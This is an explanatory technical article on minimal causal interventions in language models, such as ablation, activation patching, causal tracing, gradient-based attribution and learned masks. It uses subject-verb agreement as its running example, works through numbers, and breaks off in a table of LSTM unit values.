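# Minimal causal interventions on neurons and weights that change one behaviour of a language model

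## What is being changed, and what makes a change minimal?

In a causal intervention, researchers alter part of a language model's internal computation and measure how its predictions change, to find out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour. A minimal intervention alters as little as possible and is meant to change only that behaviour. The standard test case comes from grammar. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model normally continues with "are". A successful intervention makes it continue with "is" and leaves its other predictions unchanged.

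A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next in a text, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Weights are the network's learned numbers, and after training they are the same for every input. Activations are the values that the network's parts take on while processing a particular input. Researchers can intervene on either, but an edited weight stays changed for every later prompt.

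### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. The vector starts out representing the token, and every layer adds to it twice. First, attention heads add information copied from earlier positions, which is how the information that "keys" is plural can reach the position where the model predicts a verb. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that one position.

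The MLP consists of neurons. Neuron *i* has a vector of input weights vᵢ and a vector of output weights wᵢ. Its activation is nᵢ = g(x · vᵢ), where x is the current residual stream vector and g is a nonlinear function. The output of a layer with k neurons is

MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ

Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by a number that depends on the prompt. Setting n₂ to zero removes one term from the sum and does not change the other terms in that layer.

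After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with a learned vector for each vocabulary item. This gives the item a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one direct contribution from every attention head and every neuron (setting aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector). A neuron can also affect the logits indirectly, because its output is part of the input to later layers, which can pass it on or counteract it.

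Papers use the word "neuron" differently, which matters when comparing counts. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the values nᵢ. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) apply it to any single coordinate of a layer's output. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) use "units" to mean coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. One of their models, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers of width 1,600, so it has 76,800 such units, and the "top 1%" means 768 of them.

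Many early experiments used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sentence one word at a time, using the same weights at every step to update a hidden state. The network's neurons are the coordinates of that hidden state.

### Why subject-verb agreement

An English present-tense verb agrees in number with the head noun of its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number an attractor, and attractors sometimes lead people to use the wrong verb form.

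This makes agreement a convenient behaviour to change. The rule is exact, so nobody has to judge whether an output is correct. The wrong answer is a single known word, so an experimenter knows beforehand which word should become more probable if the intervention works. By contrast, a model could become less polite in many ways. Attractors also help distinguish a model that tracks the subject from one that matches the most recent noun.

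In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained an LSTM to predict whether the upcoming verb in Wikipedia sentences was singular or plural. Its error rate was 0.83%, but a version that received only the nouns was still right about 95% of the time, so most natural sentences are easy. With a singular subject, the full model's error rate was 0.4% when no noun intervened and 6.5% when the last intervening noun was a plural attractor. LSTMs trained only to predict the next word did considerably worse, and they fell below chance on sentences with several attractors.

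*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that by 2019 the small transformer BERT was near-perfect on the same task, even with multiple attractors. Large models now hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, but how they get the grammar right is still an open question.

### Minimal pairs and the agreement gap

Sentences differ in probability for many reasons unrelated to grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and whether its wording follows the grammar. The message can affect the probability more than the grammar does. GPT-2, a 2019 model, gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", which fits the fact that people mostly write about one moon. Researchers therefore use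 minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature under study.

To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, researchers pair a correct sentence with a version containing one error, but interventions need two correct prompts. For example, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for intervention methods, pairs "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Each prompt supplies realistic activations that an experimenter can copy into the model's run on the other prompt (activation patching).

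The agreement gap measures the result. It is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms after the same prompt:

gap = log P(are) − log P(is)

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.03 after "The keys to the cabinet". The log ratio of these probabilities is log(0.30/0.03), or about 2.3 in natural logarithms. After "The key to the cabinet", the model gives "are" 0.02 and "is" 0.40, so the log ratio is about −3.0. An intervention on the plural prompt that fully reproduces the effect of a singular subject has to lower the log ratio by 5.3. Arora and colleagues score interventions by this change, which they call the log odds-ratio.

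Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels, so the gap is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The gap can therefore be written as a sum like the one described above, in which each neuron's direct contribution is its activation times a fixed number.

The gap also shows changes that accuracy misses. An intervention that shrinks the gap from 2.3 to 0.2 has removed most of the model's preference for "are", but "are" is still the more likely verb, so accuracy doesn't change. In practice, the two measures do not always rise together. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) measured the ratio of the two verb probabilities, whose logarithm is the gap, in several sizes of GPT-2. Larger versions did not reliably have higher ratios, although larger models choose the right verb more often.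 In the medium-sized version, the ratio was higher for plural subjects than for singular ones in every construction, which is a good reason to test an intervention in both directions.

One weakness is that the gap depends only on the probabilities of "are" and "is". If an intervention cuts the probability of "are" to 0.0003 and that of "is" to 0.003, the gap flips to −2.3, but the model will almost certainly write neither word.

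### Reading a property and changing it

An older way to look for grammatical number inside a network is to train a probe. Researchers run the model on sentences labelled singular or plural, record the activations at some layer, train a small classifier to predict the label from them, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that number can be recovered from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

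The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes several ways a probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property. Later layers may never use the information it decodes. A sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns in noise.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for BERT's task. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a larger model, Llama-2-7B, by comparing linear probes. The probe fitted by ordinary least squares decoded best on its own training data, but steering the model along its direction left the intervention loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large coefficients decoded less well on that data but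 cut the loss to 7.1. Testing on held-out data revealed the problem with the least-squares probe in Llama, but not in a second, simpler testbed, where it still decoded better than the penalised probe and steering along its direction still had no effect. Even careful validation of a probe's decoding therefore doesn't establish that steering along its direction will change the model's behaviour.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The features most aligned with the probe and the features that mattered most to the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features in both groups flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, against 6% for features aligned only with the probe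 and 1% for random ones. A probe is therefore a reasonable source of candidate features, but it can't be used to determine which of them affect the output.

An intervention can isolate one component's effect on the gap because it holds the prompt fixed. The experimenter sets the component to a value it would not otherwise have and lets the computation continue. The experimenter changes nothing else, so any change in the gap must come through that component. Mueller and colleagues call this change the component's indirect effect. In the invented example, if copying in a neuron's value from the singular prompt reduces the gap from 2.3 to 0.8, the neuron's indirect effect is 1.5 out of a possible 5.3.

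Probes can also guide interventions. In a 2018 experiment that Millière describes, Giulianelli and colleagues took sentences where an LSTM got number agreement wrong and adjusted its activations to move a probe's reading towards the correct number, which improved the LSTM's accuracy. This is evidence that the network used the information about grammatical number that the probe detected, and that it had encoded the wrong number in those sentences.

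### Three meanings of "minimal"

Studies call an intervention minimal for three reasons: it changes few components, it changes their values only slightly, or it has few side effects on other predictions. These criteria are easy to confuse, and they can conflict.

In the earlier example, the gap has to fall by 5.3. If the last layer contains 100 neurons that each raise the gap by 0.5 per unit of activation, changing one neuron means lowering its activation by 10.6. Changing all 100 means lowering each by 0.106, and the total distance moved (the square root of the summed squares) is 1.06. The single-neuron edit changes the fewest components but moves ten times as far, and may well push its neuron to a value that no real sentence produces. Neither distance determines the side effects, which depend on what else the neurons' output vectors do. The single neuron might also promote "they" over "it",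 while the unrelated effects of the 100 might cancel out or add up.

The same conflict shows up in real results. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units for the smallest set of units that would flip the verb. The search also penalised side effects, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

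| Where the units are changed | Units (average) | Verb flipped | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the subject only | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.032 |
| At every word | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.075 |

The every-word intervention is the more minimal of the two by number of units, and it works better, but it disturbs the model's other predictions more than twice as much. Without the penalty, the disturbance was about six times as large (0.208 against 0.034). The count is also debatable, because with ten words before the verb, changing 3.3 units at every word alters 33 values, compared with five for the other intervention. The changes are not small either. For one of the two verb forms, the search set two of the every-word units to −1.00, the bottom of an LSTM unit's range.

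Even small changes can affect properties they weren't meant to change. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) altered BERT's encoding of the subject's grammatical number in sentences like "the boy with the keys" followed by a hidden verb. They used separate classifiers to score each method from 0 to 1 on completeness (how fully the subject's number had switched) and selectivity (how far the encoded number of the other noun, "keys", had stayed the same). In the final layer, a method that could move each coordinate by at most 0.112 scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity. A method that pushed the whole vector along a few directions found by probes scored 1.00 and 0.72. In layers 1 to 9, however, the methods that limited the change to each coordinate gave the better balance of the two scores.

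These selectivity scores come from classifiers, so they measure what a classifier can decode after the intervention, and they share all the limits of probes. De Cao and colleagues' KL divergence compares the model's predictions, which is closer to what "side effect" should mean, but it can detect damage only on the text used to measure it.

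## How are the responsible components found?

To make a small change to a model, researchers first need to find which components to change. The basic experiment, described above, is to change one component's value and record how far the agreement gap moves. Methods differ in which value they substitute and in how much computation they need. The computation is important because a large model has billions of activations to test, and most of them don't matter.

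### Ablation

The simplest replacement value is zero. In zero ablation, an experimenter sets a neuron's activation to zero or replaces an attention head's output with a vector of zeros. If the gap then shrinks a lot, the component seems to matter for agreement.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can exaggerate its role in a behaviour, because zero isn't a neutral value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They point out that later components may rely on a component's average activation as a constant. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 4 after "The key to the cabinet", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is". Zeroing the neuron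 on the plural prompt reduces the gap by 2.5, but only 0.5 of that is due to the subject's number.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. If half the prompts are singular and half plural, the average is 4.5 and the gap falls by only 0.25. An average over plural prompts alone would leave the neuron at about 5 and remove nothing about number. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name always appears twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved that clue, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

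A variant called resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen prompt. Unlike an average, this is a value the component produces on some input.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the other prompt deliberately. For agreement, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save its activations.
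2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value.
3. Compare the gap with the gap in an ordinary run on the plural prompt.
4. Repeat for the other components.

In the example, the neuron goes from 5 to 4 and the gap falls by 0.5. This is twice the effect of mean ablation, because the patch both removes evidence for a plural subject and inserts evidence for a singular one.

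The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. Similarly, patching between "key" and "keys" finds components that carry number. It misses any component that signals that a verb should come next, since that is true of both prompts.

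The direction of the patch matters too. Many experiments use a clean prompt, which the model completes correctly, and a corrupted one, which lacks the crucial information. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using an imaginary component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B:

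| How C works | Clean activation into corrupted run: which patches matter? | Corrupted activation into clean run: which patches matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| Needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

If either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce a behaviour, corrupting A alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the output only when an experimenter ablates the heads that normally do so. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components make up for about 70% of what is lost. If so, ablating a component may reveal only about 30% of its normal contribution.

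A patch also affects every later component that reads the changed value. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out which of these components matter. It lets the new value reach only a chosen target, so it can distinguish a neuron that affects the verb through a particular attention head from one that affects the logits directly. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving on to individual components and finally to the paths between them.

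### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied a framework from statistics to these experiments. In a standard example, a drug for a disease causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt and the mediator is a component.

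Let x be the plural prompt, x′ the singular prompt and z a neuron. Write z(x′) for the neuron's activation on x′, and gap(x; z ← z(x′)) for the gap on x when the experimenter sets the neuron to that value. Then:

total effect = gap(x) − gap(x′)

indirect effect of z = gap(x) − gap(x; z ← z(x′))

direct effect = gap(x) − gap(x′; z ← z(x))

Activation patching measures a neuron's indirect effect, which includes both the neuron's own contribution to the logits and any effect its output has through later layers. The direct effect covers every other route from the prompt to the logits. To measure it, the experimenter changes the prompt but holds the neuron at its old value. In a nonlinear network the two effects need not add up to the total effect, although Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did in their study of gender bias.

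That study used ratios of probabilities instead of log differences. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. Finlayson and colleagues used the same measure for agreement. With y as the probability of the wrong verb divided by that of the right one, their indirect effect for a neuron is the average over prompts of

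y(x; z ← z(x′)) / y(x) − 1

On a single prompt, this is e raised to the power of the indirect effect defined above, minus 1. A neuron's share of the total effect can differ greatly between the two scales. Suppose the gap is +3 on the plural prompt and −3 on the singular one, and patching a neuron lowers the gap from 3 to 2. On the log scale, the neuron accounts for 1 out of 6, or 17% of the total effect. On the ratio scale, it accounts for 1.7 out of 402, or 0.4%. Averages of ratios also give far more weight to the prompts with the largest effects, so it helps to check which scale each study uses before comparing their effect sizes.

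### Causal tracing

Activation patching needs a suitable second prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, avoided this requirement by corrupting the original prompt with random noise. They wanted to know where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter saves every hidden state (the residual stream vector at each layer and token).
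2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens, before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of such vectors, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter resets one state to its clean value and lets the computation continue.

The indirect effect of a state is the increase in the answer's probability between the second run and the third:

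indirect effect = P(Seattle, with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens in 1,000 factual statements given to GPT-2 XL. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state to its original value, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 of those points. A state with a large effect carries information needed for the right answer, but it isn't necessarily the best place to edit a fact.

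*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the procedure to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It uses the same level of noise and expresses each effect as a percentage of the probability that the noise removed. By that measure, Meng and colleagues' best single state recovered about 47%. When the 2026 study traces attention or MLP outputs instead of whole states, it restores several adjacent layers together, because one layer's output contributes too little to detect alone. A peak in the results therefore identifies a group of layers, not a single one.

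### Why researchers can't test everything

Every patch requires running the model again. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per position. Testing them one at a time would take as many runs for one pair of prompts, and a reliable estimate requires averaging over many pairs.

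Searching for sets of components is much harder. GPT-2 XL's 76,800 residual stream coordinates form nearly 3 billion pairs, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional coordinate. Testing components separately doesn't solve this, because two that seem to have no effect alone may matter together, as the "either A or B" case showed. To avoid testing every set, Vig and colleagues either took the components with the largest individual effects or built up a set greedily, repeatedly adding whichever component increased the joint effect most. In GPT-2 small, they needed only 10 of the 144 attention heads to match the gender-bias effect of intervening on all of them. The greedy method accounts for overlap between components but needs many more runs, and neither method is certain to find the best set.

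### Estimating effects with gradients

A gradient gives the rate at which the gap changes as an activation changes. One backward pass, the same kind of computation that training uses, gives this rate for every activation in the model at once. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts:

estimated indirect effect of z = (z(x) − z(x′)) · ∂gap/∂z

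The experimenter computes the gradient on x. For the neuron with activations of 5 and 4 and a gradient of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5, which is exact because that neuron's effect changes linearly with its activation. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the effect is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving the input from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens often in attention, where a head that already gives almost all its weight to one token barely responds to small changes. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly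 and uses gradients only for the rest of the network.

Gradient-based estimates can also be wrong when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the gap by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 10%, the estimated effect is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. AtP* reduces the risk of such errors by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

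#### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution to the flat-region problem is to measure the gradient at many points between the two values and take the average. They applied it to a network's inputs, such as pixels. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version for activations:

IG(z) = (z(x) − z(x′)) · ∫₀¹ ∂gap/∂z dα, with the gradient taken at z = z(x′) + α(z(x) − z(x′))

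As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves from its value on the singular prompt to its value on the plural one. In the example with the flat region, the gradient is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer of 1.

If only one neuron changes and everything else stays as it was on x, the integral equals the neuron's true indirect effect, but computing it separately for every neuron would be slower than patching. Changing many neurons together lets them share the computation. Their scores then add up to the effect of changing all of them, but an individual score is no longer exact. In practice, researchers also approximate the integral with a sum over a few steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues use ten steps.

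#### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. An equivalent description is that RelP takes the gradient through a simplified copy of the model:

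RelP(z) = (z(x) − z(x′)) · ∂gap/∂z, computed with the nonlinear parts frozen

The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, each nonlinear operation acts as though part of it were a constant, fixed at the value it had on this prompt:

| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation | Divides a vector by a measure of its size | Treats the divisor as a constant |
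| SiLU, a common activation function | Multiplies x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 | Treats σ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | Adds up information from earlier tokens, using attention weights | Treats the attention weights as constants |
| Gate | Multiplies two numbers, a and b | Passes half the usual gradient to each |

SiLU is an example of why this helps. Its minimum is −0.28, at x = −1.28, where the gradient is zero, so ordinary attribution would give no credit to anything that feeds into a neuron at that point. The frozen version uses the slope σ(−1.28) = 0.22, which gives the output of −0.28 when multiplied by x. The rule for gates prevents double counting, since a and b would otherwise each get credit for the whole product.

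Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from a task of choosing the right name. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. But RelP requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and because it freezes the attention weights, its backward pass ignores a component's influence on where a head attends.

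When there is no second prompt, researchers can use z(x) alone instead of z(x) − z(x′). This compares the neuron's activation with zero, so it has the same weakness as zero ablation. A neuron with an activation of 5 on both the singular and the plural prompt doesn't distinguish between them, but it can still score highly on either. Averaging over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts reduces this problem if the score always measures support for the correct verb, because a constant push towards "are" raises the neuron's score on plural prompts and lowers it on singular ones.

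#### Checking the candidates

All these scores are predictions of what an intervention would do. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use RelP as a "hypothesis generator" to rank neurons for subject-verb agreement, then ablate and patch the top ones in the original model. Kramár and colleagues likewise actually patch each candidate, in ranked order.

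Testing only the high-scoring components removes false positives but misses any neuron that wrongly gets a low score. To look for such neurons, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked components. If patching these subsets has little effect, the list is unlikely to have missed a component with a large effect.

### Four measures of a candidate set

Once researchers have a candidate set, they need to measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Yao and colleagues use two measures based on the agreement gap. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when they replace the set's activations with their averages. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards the other prompt's gap when they patch the set:

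necessity = (gap on x − gap after ablation) / gap on x

sufficiency = (gap on x − gap after patching) / (gap on x − gap on x′)

In an invented example, a model has a gap of +3 on the plural prompt and −3 on the singular one. Ablating a set of neurons on the plural prompt reduces the gap to +1, and patching in their values from the singular prompt changes it to −2.

necessity = (3 − 1) / 3 = 67%

sufficiency = (3 − (−2)) / (3 − (−3)) = 5/6 = 83%

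After the ablation, the model still assigns "are" about 2.7 times the probability of "is". After the patch, it assigns "is" about 7 times the probability of "are", compared with 20 times for a real singular subject. The two percentages have different denominators because a successful ablation should remove the preference, while a successful patch should reverse it.

The other two measures come from research on circuits. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model, and complete if it includes all the components that the model uses for the task. Arora and colleagues express these as numbers, using mean ablation:

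faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit intact − gap with everything ablated) / (gap of the full model − gap with everything ablated)

completeness = (gap with only the circuit ablated − gap with everything ablated) / (gap of the full model − gap with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose that ablating everything in the invented model leaves a gap of 0.2, and that ablating everything except the chosen neurons leaves 2.5. Faithfulness is then 2.3/2.8, or 82%. Ablating the neurons left a gap of 1, so completeness is 0.8/2.8, or 29%. Completeness and necessity describe the same experiment from opposite ends: if ablating everything left a gap of exactly zero, completeness would be 1 minus necessity. (Sundararajan and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, the rule that attributions add up to the total change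 in output. Canby and colleagues use it for how fully an encoded property has switched.)

Sufficiency and faithfulness are easy to confuse, but their scores can differ enormously. A sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model working, so later layers can pass on and amplify the patched information. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit. Patching the vector that represents "keys" before the first layer would score 100% on sufficiency, because it amounts to changing the word, but that vector alone would achieve almost nothing in a faithfulness test. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because it's hard to define "everything else" when testing a single component.

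None of these scores shows that a set is minimal, because the whole model is perfectly faithful and adding irrelevant neurons to a good set barely changes its scores. Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was minimal, meaning that it contained no components irrelevant to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

### How the replacement value changes the answer

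The neuron with activations of 5 and 4 lowered the gap by 2.5 under zero ablation, 0.25 under mean ablation and 0.5 under patching. A second neuron, with activations of 1 and −1 and the same influence per unit, would lower it by 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The second neuron distinguishes singular from plural more strongly, and mean ablation and patching both rank it higher, but zero ablation gives the wrong order in this case.

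Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found that the choice matters in a real model. An ablation can do damage by deleting information that the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant value that harms the model's predictions least. They tested attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. For the median component, this best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They reason that the rest of the damage from zero and mean ablation comes entirely from spoofing, so most of what these two methods measured wasn't a loss of information.

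Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking obtained by swapping in values from sentences with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the best constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit must include more components to keep performing well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers, which makes the irrelevant component look important.

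Corrupting the prompt with noise can also change which layers appear important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the factual-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, corrupting the subject either with noise or by swapping in another subject. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapping, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out from the other layers. They suspect that noise pushes the model's activations outside their normal range, and they recommend swapping. However, they don't dismiss the results from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

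Faithfulness scores for whole circuits also depend on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. The studies differed in the replacement value, in which token positions they changed, and in whether they changed whole components or only the connections between them. In the paper's own tests, small changes in method often led to significantly different scores for the same circuit. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same replacement values and ablated the same parts of the model.

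## How is the smallest change that works computed?

Ranking components by their separate effects leaves two things open: which of them to change together, and what values to give them. The answer depends on whether "smallest" means the fewest neurons or the shortest movement. Both would be easy to work out if the gap depended linearly on the activations, so that adding a vector δ to them changed the gap by g · δ, where g is the gradient. Suppose the gap has to fall by an amount c. One neuron is then enough, and the best choice is the neuron with the largest gradient, because it has to move least. The shortest movement instead changes every neuron in proportion to its gradient:

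δ = −c g / ‖g‖²

In a linear network, the smallest change that works has length c/‖g‖. In the earlier example with 100 neurons, ‖g‖ is 5, which gives the distance of 1.06. Real networks aren't linear, and a useful intervention has to work on many sentences, so researchers have to search for the smallest change or approximate it.

### A mask that training can adjust

De Cao and colleagues search for the neurons and their new values at the same time. A mask m has one entry per neuron, which is 1 if the intervention replaces that neuron's activation and 0 if it leaves the neuron alone. A second vector, b, holds the replacement values. With h as the LSTM's hidden state and the multiplication done entry by entry, the altered state is

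h′ = (1 − m) · h + m · b

In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a second prompt. Here the search learns the replacement values, b. It learns one set for making the verb singular and another for making it plural, and each set has to work for every sentence.

The search tries to minimise a ratio of probabilities, summed over the training sentences:

ratio = P(verb the model originally preferred) / P(other verb)

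The logarithm of this ratio is the agreement gap, and a ratio below 1 means the verb has flipped. Using the ratio instead of its logarithm focuses the search on sentences whose verb hasn't flipped yet. Lowering a ratio from 10 to 5 reduces the sum by 5, while lowering one from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces it by only 0.45.

Nothing so far stops the search from replacing every neuron. De Cao and colleagues therefore limit the number of ones in the mask, known as its L₀ norm, to a budget. They handle the limit with a Lagrangian, which turns it into a price λ per neuron:

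sum of ratios + λ × (neurons changed − budget)

Training adjusts m and b to lower this total and adjusts λ to raise it. While the mask is over budget, λ rises, so each changed neuron adds more to the total. Once the mask is under budget, λ falls, though never below zero. A final term penalises side effects. It is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention, averaged over every word of the sentence.

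One obstacle remains, which is that gradient methods need to make small adjustments and there is nothing between 0 and 1 for a mask entry to move through. De Cao and colleagues borrow a solution from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, who wanted to remove unneeded weights from a network during training. Each mask entry becomes a random variable with an adjustable parameter θ. To sample it, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then compute

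s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + θ) / τ)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how tightly the samples cluster at the two ends. The second line stretches s to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so m follows what is called the Hard Concrete distribution. With θ = 0 and τ = 0.5, m is exactly 0 in 23% of samples, exactly 1 in another 23%, and in between in the rest. The in-between values provide a gradient, and the exact zeros leave a neuron unchanged.

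It also makes the neuron count smooth. The probability that m isn't zero is σ(θ + 2.4τ), and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of changed neurons. With τ = 0.5, a neuron with θ = −3 adds 0.14 to this number, and training can reduce that by lowering θ. After training, De Cao and colleagues set each entry to 1 if its expected value is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.

### What the search found in an LSTM

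De Cao and colleagues trained the mask on 11,000 synthetic sentences and tested it on 1,000 more. As described earlier, changing five units at the subject flipped most verbs, and changing about three at every word flipped nearly all of them but had larger side effects. These are the replacement values for the change at the subject, averaged over ten runs of the search:

| Unit | Value for a singular verb | Value for a plural verb | Runs that chose the unit |
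| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79 | −0.93 | 0.96 | 100% |
| 93 | 0.94 | −0.81 | 100% |
| 498 | 0.96 | −0.92 | 100% |
| 630 | 0.91 | −0.34 | 100% |
| 571 | −0.96 | 0.87 | 60% |
| 357 | −0.97 | 0.83 | 30% |

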